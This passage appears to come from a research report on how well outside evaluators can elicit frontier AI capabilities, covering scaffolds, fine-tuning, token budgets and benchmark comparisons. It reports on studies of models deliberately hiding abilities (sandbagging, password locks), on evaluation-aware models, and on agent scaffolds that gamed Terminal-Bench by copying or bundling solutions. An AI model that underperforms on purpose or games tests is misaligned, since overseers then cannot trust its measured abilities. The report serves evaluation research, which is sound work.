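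Training can also make a scaffold's method useless. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic built a scaffold that cleared the window. Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so clearing the window became "dead weight". An outsider who discovered this method while testing Sonnet 4.5 would have found a real improvement, but it would have lasted for only one generation of models.

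Other developers have used reinforcement learning to replace whole workflows. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a research agent whose score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot credited almost all of the increase to reinforcement learning and said that hand-built workflows need frequent repair as models change. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model learns to create sub-agents and give them tasks, which had been the scaffold designer's job.

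*SkillScaffold* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether a model can keep the gains from a scaffold. During training, the model received written advice on tasks that it could not solve alone. The researchers later retested it without the advice on tasks where the advice had helped. Its success rate without advice had risen by 16.6 to 65 points across four benchmarks since an early stage of training, though the interval for one benchmark extended to zero. The retested tasks came from the training set, so the model may partly have been remembering them.

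### What training leaves for scaffolds to add

Training the same model cannot replace every scaffold. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, inside a scaffold that arranged 85 calls to the model in a tree. The bottom calls proposed solutions, and the calls above combined them. The scaffold reached 43.6% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of the scaffold's work and had it answer in a single pass, but its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Training a model with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion closed the gap.

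They also proved that some gaps of this kind are unavoidable, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. One example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. Each step only requires looking up whether two points are directly connected. A scaffold can keep a list of the points it has reached and work outwards until it finds the destination or runs out of points. A model with a fixed number of layers and a short chain of thought can do each lookup, but it can't carry out the whole search for every network.

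The result applies less strongly to today's leading models, which reason at great length. In an arithmetic experiment by Gai and colleagues, a longer chain of thought alone did as well as the scaffold. They also trained their models by imitation of transcripts rather than by reinforcement. Outsiders can probably still gain something from scaffolds that coordinate many calls to a model, though these use much more computation.

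A scaffold may also fit a trained model badly. *AgentSpec* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved models when they worked alone, but that they did not always make good use of a memory module added later. Models trained with summaries of their own history worked better with such additions. Developers can take advantage of this by training a model and its scaffold together. OpenAI, for instance, included training tasks to make GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work better in the Codex command-line program. However, in METR's November 2025 test, its own scaffold seemed to do better than Codex's.

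Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably, and *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work on both sides. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of one project's training, reports greater reliability. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts fell by about three. The advantage of picking the best of 64 attempts over taking the first therefore shrank by about five points. In this case, the training mostly gave ordinary users a benefit that an evaluator could already have had by making many attempts and picking the best.

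### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

METR's experiment used models from 2023. A more recent comparison is between AISI's two tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. AISI tested two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its development. It used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out an entire attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" centres on the systems that control industrial equipment.

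According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the "Cooling Tower" network and could not complete that test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

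With only ten attempts each, the differences in success could be due to luck. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37 for 3 versus 6 successes out of 10, and about 0.21 for 0 versus 3. Results on other benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the recent trend. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This estimate did not use the "Cooling Tower" successes.

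A developer's work on a single model between two checkpoints can apparently improve it as much as several months of progress across the whole industry. AISI similarly concluded that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the most advanced AI can do. An outsider who receives an early checkpoint may therefore publish a lower score than the developer for reasons unrelated to elicitation.

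However, we can't attribute the difference to post-training, because neither Anthropic's name for the model nor AISI's results show what changed. Anthropic may have done more reinforcement learning on hacking or on agent tasks in general, continued the initial training, or made the model less likely to refuse or give up. AISI also did not report how far extra elicitation could have raised the earlier checkpoint's score, which is the other half of METR's comparison. AISI expected results to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so the earlier checkpoint might have completed "Cooling Tower" with a larger token budget.

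### When a little training recovers what prompts cannot

Some useful training needs very little computing power. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how to recover a skill that a model has but does not show. Natural examples are hard to study because nobody knows how well the model could do, so the researchers hid skills themselves. In one case, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to do its best when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. They then tried to restore its full performance without the password.

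On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains little information. If the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed low however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could often make up for poor demonstrations, as long as they were not too poor and the researchers could recognise a good answer.

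Researchers have since built stronger locks. Prompts could still bring out the right answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, for example if the evaluator showed the model some solved questions or wrote the first words of its reply. On programming tasks, prompts failed against the stronger lock and only training recovered the skill. This is likely because a multiple-choice answer needs one correct letter, while a working program needs many correct lines in a row.

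In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested elicitation by splitting into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on some tests, and the other had to identify those two. In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompts were particularly misleading because Cedar, one of the two models that hid their ability, improved less in response to them than some of the honest models did.

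In the second phase, the investigators could train the models. They restored Cedar's full performance by fine-tuning it repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model. A later analysis found that this would also have worked on Oak, the other hiding model, which the investigators didn't have time to train on the relevant task. Training the models not to refuse requests did not help, although it had worked against some earlier locks.

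Oak's result also shows why it is hard to tell whether training has recovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. Oak scored 13 points higher on a set of hacking tasks when given its password, and about 35 points higher after training on a single demonstration. The lock can account for only 13 of those points. An honest model might also have made the rest of the improvement, and one honest model did gain 10 points on science questions. An evaluator without the password could not have separated the two effects. This matters more to someone trying to catch a model hiding its ability than to someone who wants to know the most a model can do.

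These experiments used artificial locks, which may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises naturally. They still suggest that outsiders could do the most important training to reveal hidden skills at almost no cost, if developers let them fine-tune the models. Charnock and colleagues also argue for fine-tuning access, because it would give a more reliable upper limit on a model's abilities. It would not close the whole gap with developers because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, this kind of fine-tuning does not reveal what a model could gain from tools, scaffolds or a very large training run.

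### What it takes to establish an upper limit

An evaluator needs a further argument to treat a score as an upper bound and not just a lower bound. Redwood Research has set out what that argument must contain, which depends on whether the concern is what people might do with the model or what the model might do by itself.

If the concern is misuse by people, the evaluator has to show that its testers are more capable than the attackers they represent. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to use a model. This argument works only while conditions stay fixed. Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can apply any scaffold or training method invented later, and no test team can represent all future researchers. If the weights stay secure, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve.

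If the concern is the model's own behaviour, the evaluator has to show that it did not perform worse in the test than it would in use. One option is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model. The evaluator lists reasons the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harm, a habit of imitating people, or sandbagging, and argues that helpful-only training would have removed most of them because they would have appeared during that training too. Sandbagging is the difficult case because a model could do it only on the few tests that matter most. Redwood thought that models at the time could not sandbag so selectively, but this is less reassuring now that models often recognise tests.

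The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. For this to give an upper limit, three things have to be true:

- Any underperformance on the final test must also occur on the training tasks. Suppose that an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five. A model that holds back only on collusion with other AIs will keep that secret if the collusion task is among the other five.
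- The training must penalise underperformance. It may not do so if human graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best, or if the model's best strategy is one that people wouldn't demonstrate. In one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.
- The training must actually remove the underperformance. A handful of demonstrations may be too few. In reinforcement learning, the model could also avoid ever trying its best strategy, so that the training never rewards it.

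Experiments with locked models test the last of these conditions best, but they can't confirm it in general, because researchers can only check whether training recovers a skill they already knew was there.

An upper limit needs to reflect only what the person or model of concern could achieve, which is often less than the developer's best result. An outside evaluator can therefore estimate a useful upper limit on what amateurs could do with a model even if the developer gets much higher scores. To do the same for a state that steals the weights and can afford months of post-training, the evaluator would have to match a developer's training as well as its prompts and scaffolds. Few organisations other than developers could do that.

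## Do developers' own agent programs beat the ones evaluators use?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which are scaffolds around their own models. METR measures most of its time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Some people doubt METR's results because the companies have put so much work into making Claude Code and Codex good at software engineering. If they are right, METR's time horizons are too low, and developers are ahead of outsiders in scaffolds as well as in training.

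### How the four scaffolds work

ReAct is a simple loop. The model chooses one action, such as a shell command. The scaffold runs it and shows the model the result, and the model chooses the next action.

Triframe adds several steps before each action. An advisor, a separate call to the model, suggests a strategy. Several actors then propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare all the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. On the room-bookings task, one actor might propose submitting the function immediately while another proposes testing it first, and good raters would choose the test. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

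Codex is closer to ReAct. Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes its design in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Codex sends the model instructions written for that specific model, a list of tools and a description of the working folder. The tools include a shell, a web search and a way to update a written plan. Codex uses compaction when the conversation grows too long. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool, and Codex then waits for a reply.

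Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. A subagent normally begins with an empty context window and returns only a summary, so its intermediate work doesn't fill the main conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the user as part of the loop. The user can interrupt at any time, and the model can ask the user questions.

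Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also optimised its product for its own models, while METR has not optimised ReAct or Triframe for any one company's models.

### METR's comparison

In February 2026 METR published a direct comparison. METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It modified both products slightly to show the model how many tokens it had left and to retry requests that timed out.

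A time horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. METR used the bootstrap to estimate how much this matters. Suppose scaffolds A and B attempt the same ten tasks. Both solve six, only A solves another two, only B solves one, and neither solves the last, so A leads by 8 to 7. To make a bootstrap sample, we draw ten tasks at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks can repeat and others can be left out. We then recount each scaffold's score. A leads in about 62% of such samples, B leads in about 18%, and the rest are ties, so A's lead could easily have come from the choice of tasks.

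METR made this comparison using time horizons rather than counts of solved tasks. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, about the same as a coin toss. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe won about 85%. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires one scaffold to win at least 97.5% of the samples.

These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold led, not the size of its lead. Noise could hide a moderate difference in either direction. METR concluded that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models.

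METR checked whether its set-up was unfair to Claude Code and Codex by reading transcripts from tasks on which they did much worse than its own scaffolds. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. METR did not look for unexpectedly bad results from its own scaffolds, so the check could raise only the scores of Claude Code and Codex.

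Claude Code and Codex might also need more tokens than METR allowed. METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off as it used more tokens, so METR repeated that measurement with a budget of 32 million. The time horizon barely changed.

Some failures in the transcripts seem related to the products' designs. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report to a user who did not exist, and offered to do further work such as saving the changes to version control. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR wondered whether the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its to-do list. In another task, the model could query a function only a limited number of times. In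 several runs it used most of its queries on an automated script that didn't print the results.

METR also had preliminary results for each model in its other scaffold. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct, and GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe, the more complicated scaffold. The main comparison matched each company's product against the METR scaffold that seemed to suit the model better. An evaluator who used the same scaffold for every model might have done worse than the developers.

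### Was the test fair to Claude Code and Codex?

People mostly use these products interactively, checking the work as it proceeds. In METR's tests, agents had to finish each task alone, and METR thought this partly explained why the products had no clear advantage. This limits what we can conclude about the products' value to customers, but it matters less for METR's purpose of measuring what models can do without help.

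METR tested GPT-5 in Codex, although OpenAI also had GPT-5-Codex, a version tuned for coding. METR thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex would be much better at using the Codex scaffold, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large effect, equal to roughly four to seven months of progress at the rate time horizons have grown with new models.

The best available evidence comes from METR's November 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained partly for use in Codex. METR estimated the model's time horizon at less than one hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. Differences between the task sets, or set-up faults like those METR repaired in February, may have lowered the Codex result. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that a model trained for Codex needs Codex to do its best.

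METR also acknowledged that its adaptations of both products were rough. It expected that minor changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, could make them moderately better, so a comparison with those changes might slightly favour the developers. In earlier trials of Claude Code with two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, METR had found no major improvement.

### Public coding leaderboards

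Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Its organisers wrote their own agent, Terminus, because some companies' agents don't work with other companies' models. They describe it as intentionally simple, so that it doesn't favour any one model. The leaderboard for version 2.1, which has 89 tasks, lists six models in both their developer's agent and Terminus 2. The organisers ran these tests themselves.

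| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 (Codex) | 78.2% ± 2.4 | 5.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 (Claude Code) | 74.6% ± 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 (Claude Code) | 66.1% ± 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 (Claude Code) | 80.4% ± 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% ± 2.9 | 0.4 |
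| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's scaffolds scored about three to five points higher than Terminus 2, a difference of two to five tasks. If the margins are standard errors, none of these four leads is statistically significant alone. But because all four favor the developer's scaffold, OpenAI and Anthropic probably do have a small advantage on this test. Google's scaffold did no better than Terminus 2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and considerably worse with Gemini 3 Pro.

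The gap used to be much larger for some models. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Codex and only 54.8% in Terminus 2. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% in Codex and 36.9% in Terminus 2. An evaluator who tested these models only in Terminus 2 would have underestimated them by more than 20 points. The cause is unclear, but it may be that OpenAI writes Codex's instructions for each model, and a small model may have more trouble with an unfamiliar format. The gap fell to about five points with GPT-5.5.

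Faulty tasks can also reverse a comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, its developer's scaffold, and 62.9% in Terminus 2, an independent one. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes later repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution, and others had instructions that did not match their tests. On the repaired version, the same model scored 70.1% in Claude Code and 63.8% in Terminus 2.

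This makes it hard to interpret the most impressive result for an outside scaffold. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* that Opus 4.6 scored 74.7% on version 2.0 in the Terminus-KIRA scaffold, 16.7 points more than in Claude Code. Repairs to the benchmark's faulty tasks later raised Claude Code's score by 12.1 points, so those tasks may account for much of the gap, although the repairs might have raised Terminus-KIRA's score too.

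Some independent scaffolds got high scores on the older versions improperly. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, and Pilot came with the tests it was supposed to pass. Pilot's makers said this was an accident. In several runs, ForgeCode downloaded the solution from the internet and copied it into its notes. Terminal-Bench removed OB-1 and Pilot from the leaderboard and changed the scores of the affected ForgeCode runs to zero. It did not list Terminus-KIRA among these cases.

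According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), Anthropic reported Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for Claude models using mini-SWE-agent, a program from Princeton, rather than its own Claude Code. Fable 5 scored 84.3% in mini-SWE-agent, even though the weaker Opus 4.8 took over 20.9% of the attempts after safety refusals. That is about the same as Fable 5's score in Claude Code on the public leaderboard. Anthropic may have chosen mini-SWE-agent to make comparisons with other companies' models easier, but a company would probably not give up a large advantage in a score that it publishes to promote a new model.

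Developers' own figures can differ from those of the benchmark's organisers. OpenAI reported a Terminal-Bench score of 88.0% for GPT-5.5, while the organisers measured 83.4% using Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. Anthropic measured about 83% using mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI's agent program therefore has almost no advantage over mini-SWE-agent when we use the organisers' figure, although OpenAI's own figure would suggest that OpenAI gets about five points more out of the model.

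A comparison on harder and more varied tasks also found no clear winner. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* selected 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks after removing many faulty ones. GPT-5.5 solved 24.7% in Codex and 21.2% in Terminus 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12.2% in Gemini CLI and 7.3% in Terminus 2. Opus 4.8 solved 13 tasks in Claude Code and 14 in Terminus 2. None of the differences was statistically significant.

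Models tended to solve different tasks in the two scaffolds. GPT-5.5 solved 26 tasks in at least one scaffold, but only 11 in both. An evaluator who tried both and counted every success would report a higher score than with either one alone. Some of this gain would come from luck, because a model that rarely solves a task may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even in the same scaffold.

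The clearest systematic difference was in tasks with images. Terminus 2 handles only text, so a model running in it can't see a chessboard or a graph. Besides the three models above, the test included six open-weight models, which ran in Claude Code and Terminus 2. Across all nine models, when the two scaffolds got different results on a task that depended on an image, the company's scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) did better 12 times and Terminus 2 did better once. On other tasks, the companies' scaffolds did better 37 times and Terminus 2 did better 39 times. An evaluator could remove most of the disadvantage on image tasks by adding an image tool, which requires no new method.

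Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard compares Claude Code with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's own coding agent, on bugs in business software. Opus 4.6 fixed 65.7% of the bugs when run in Claude Code and 66.9% when run in Copilot, with overlapping margins of error. Microsoft is not an outside evaluator and has an interest in the result, but this is another case in which Anthropic's scaffold had no clear advantage with Anthropic's model.

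### Does parity mean that outsiders are skilled?

Scaffolds mattered a great deal not long ago. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the strongest available model in a simple ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent, which used the best scaffold built outside AISI, on a set of software engineering problems called SWE-bench. The better scaffold's advantage was greatest in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. At that time, a new model in a simple scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

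The two lines had begun to converge in AISI's most recent tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. AISI was unsure whether scaffolds had become less useful, scores were approaching the benchmark's ceiling, or builders had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models. METR's comparison makes the ceiling a less likely explanation, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 still failed many of METR's longer tasks. Developers have also trained models to plan and check their own work, so they need scaffolds less for those steps.

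A bad match between model and scaffold can still lower accuracy substantially. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a preregistered test of five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. One scaffold was ReAct, another used planners, actors and raters, and the third had the model write a plan before carrying it out. The choice of scaffold alone changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

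Parity therefore mainly suggests that a complicated scaffold now adds little to a simple one that works. METR's ReAct scaffold is about the simplest agent anyone could build, and it did as well as Claude Code with Opus 4.5. METR probably didn't match Anthropic through an unusual talent for design, because we would then expect its scaffold to contain something that Claude Code lacked. METR's own scaffolds had also added little in its 2024 experiment with GPT-4.

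Evaluators still need the skill to avoid large mistakes, such as keeping a model in a scaffold that doesn't suit it or failing to notice that the scoring code rejects correct answers. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of tasks before measuring performance on a larger, separate set. The scaffolds it can choose from include Claude Code and Codex. When a company's public scaffold is better, METR can use it, so a public scaffold gives its developer little lasting advantage over a careful evaluator.

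Developers' private scaffolds could perform differently from Claude Code and Codex. Those products have to be fast, affordable and easy for a person to control, and a company that wanted only the highest score might build something else. Some of the companies' work may also improve efficiency rather than the success rate. On Harbor-Index, the six open-weight models solved about as many tasks in Claude Code as in Terminus 2, but used about 18,000 output tokens per attempt in Claude Code and 33,000 in Terminus 2.

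These comparisons may already be out of date. Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July because the leading models' scores on many of the older tasks had become too close together. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports a top score of 64.8% on the next version, for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, so a better scaffold would have more room to make a difference. But both leaderboards list each model in only one scaffold, so they don't show whether an outsider's scaffold would do as well.

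## Did evaluators discover the gains from larger token budgets?

In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular reported that common evaluation settings stop AI agents too early. With a much larger token budget, recent models solved hacking tasks that had seemed too hard for them. Almost anyone could reproduce this result, since it takes money and patience more than a clever scaffold. But OpenAI had published the general principle by 2024 and applied it to its own hacking tests four months before that report.

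The principle concerns inference compute (also called test-time compute), the computation a model uses while working on an answer. A token budget is the usual way to limit it.

### The hacking tests

AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the response to it. Both used compaction or something similar so a model could continue after filling its context window. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

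Older models also did better with more tokens, but newer ones gained more. Because the models ran in the same type of scaffold, AISI thought the ability to use a large token budget depended on the model, although it couldn't measure precisely how much the scaffold contributed. It had enough runs to show that the effect was real but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

AISI and Irregular dated the change to about November 2025. Before then, many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and with a larger budget they mostly kept failing for longer. An evaluator who had tried 50 million tokens in 2024 would probably have found little gain. Larger budgets became useful because developers changed the models.

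A companion paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on longer attacks in the two cyber ranges described earlier. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the person running the model needed no particular skill.

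Newer models made a bigger difference than larger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8, nearly six times as many. A 59% gain from a larger budget would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported for it elsewhere.

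### What a doubling buys, and what it costs

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters, AISI described a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase, or log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 doublings, so the 25-point gain comes to about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would succeed about 10% of the time with 4 million tokens, 16% with 8 million, 21% with 16 million and 27% with 32 million. Adding 2 million tokens to the original 2 million would raise the success rate as much as adding 16 million to 16 million. To get from 30% to 40%, the model would need another 1.9 doublings, for a total of about 180 million tokens. The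 pattern has to break at some point because a success rate can't pass 100%, but an evaluator can't tell where without paying for the longer runs.

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60. Running a suite of 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 for one model in one scaffold, or $60,000 if every run cost $60. The repeats are worth paying for because a model that can solve a task only some of the time will often fail it in a single run.

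Trying five scaffolds would cost an evaluator about $50,000. That is a lot for a university group but 0.5% of the US testing centre's $10 million annual budget, and AISI's budget is about eight times as large. Irregular's costs were similar, from under $1 a run for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Since government evaluators could afford larger token budgets, they probably used small ones for so long because increasing them hadn't helped much before.

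Irregular also proposed choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a model tries a hard task ten times at each of three budgets. At $1 a run it never succeeds. At $5 a run it succeeds twice, for $25 per success. At $20 a run it succeeds three times, for about $67 per success. The middle budget is the most economical, and AISI and Irregular both found that, on their difficult tasks, cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. This method is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but less suitable for finding the most a model can do. In this example, it would lead the evaluator to stop at a 20% success rate when a larger budget would have given 30%.

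### Software, mathematics and medicine

AISI had tested only hacking in March, and it said that other fields needed more work. It published that work in the middle of the year. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five public benchmarks. All the models ran in one ReAct-style scaffold with compaction, and each could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right or what it had scored, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved.

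The researchers then compared these results with what the same runs had achieved by the point at which a typical published test would have stopped them:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical published budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
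| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

When the published budgets span a range, the gain is measured from the largest one. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

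AISI's summary for general readers, *More compute, more capability*, gives a much larger figure for software, a gain of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is probably a relative increase, because the summary also gives a 22% gain for Humanity's Last Exam at up to 5 million tokens, which can't mean percentage points. The technical paper found a gain of only about 12 points on that benchmark, from a far lower starting budget. Average success on the two software benchmarks was about 66% at the largest budgets, so a relative gain of 25% would be roughly 13 points.

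The two software figures differ mostly because they start from different budgets. Terminal-Bench limits time rather than tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues had to convert its time limits to tokens. The shortest limit, 10 minutes, came to about 0.9 million tokens, and the longest, 3.3 hours, to about 7.3 million. The gain of 1.3 points assumes that every task gets the longest limit. But the median limit is 15 minutes, so for most tasks the published budget is near the bottom of the range. The true gain over a published score is therefore probably between 1.3 and 13 points. It may be closer to 1.3, since tasks with short limits presumably need the fewest tokens.

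On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggested that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. Larger budgets may not help with all computer security work, either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with spending on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, but that on BOTS v1, a defensive one, the best-scoring run, by Claude Opus 4.8, cost less than some lower-scoring runs.

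Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from extra guesses. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. Letting models submit repeatedly raised their success rate by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without it. A person who asks a model a hard question usually has nobody to check its guesses. In hacking tasks, a model can check for itself whether an attack worked, so the gains AISI found there are closer to what a real user could get.

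A larger budget can also go to several shorter attempts instead of one long one. Splitting the same number of tokens among ten independent attempts, and counting a success if any worked, raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro it added only about 3 points. Newer models gained less from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Evaluators who already made many short attempts would therefore have missed part of what recent models can do.

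### Time horizons that depend on the budget

In AISI's summary, the estimated 80% time horizon for hacking rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million for the most advanced models. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon that METR usually quotes. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Since newer models gain more from extra tokens, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons appeared to double every eight months at the lower budget, they would appear to double every five months at the higher one.

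The lower budget in this comparison was AISI's own. AISI had estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every 4.7 months, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and had noted that the limit might make models look weaker than they were. The 12-hour difference is therefore a correction to AISI's earlier method, and it doesn't show that any developer had underestimated its model by that much.

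The difference may also be somewhat exaggerated. AISI estimated performance at lower budgets by counting a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within the lower budget. This avoids differences due to luck, because both estimates use the same runs. But a model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked faster or submitted a rough answer. METR has seen something similar in its tests, where some models' scores jump at the end of the budget because the scaffold sends them a reminder to submit.

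### METR's evidence on software tasks

AISI acknowledged in March that METR had found otherwise for some software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon had barely changed when METR checked it at 32 million tokens, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had gained only modestly beyond 5 million. METR concluded from its curves for several models that those models were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets. It also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. This scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, though METR had spent much less time refining it.

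METR (2026) returned to the subject in a July note on how to measure ability. The note cited AISI's curves but still expected agents' returns to extra spending to flatten sooner than people's on most of today's tasks.

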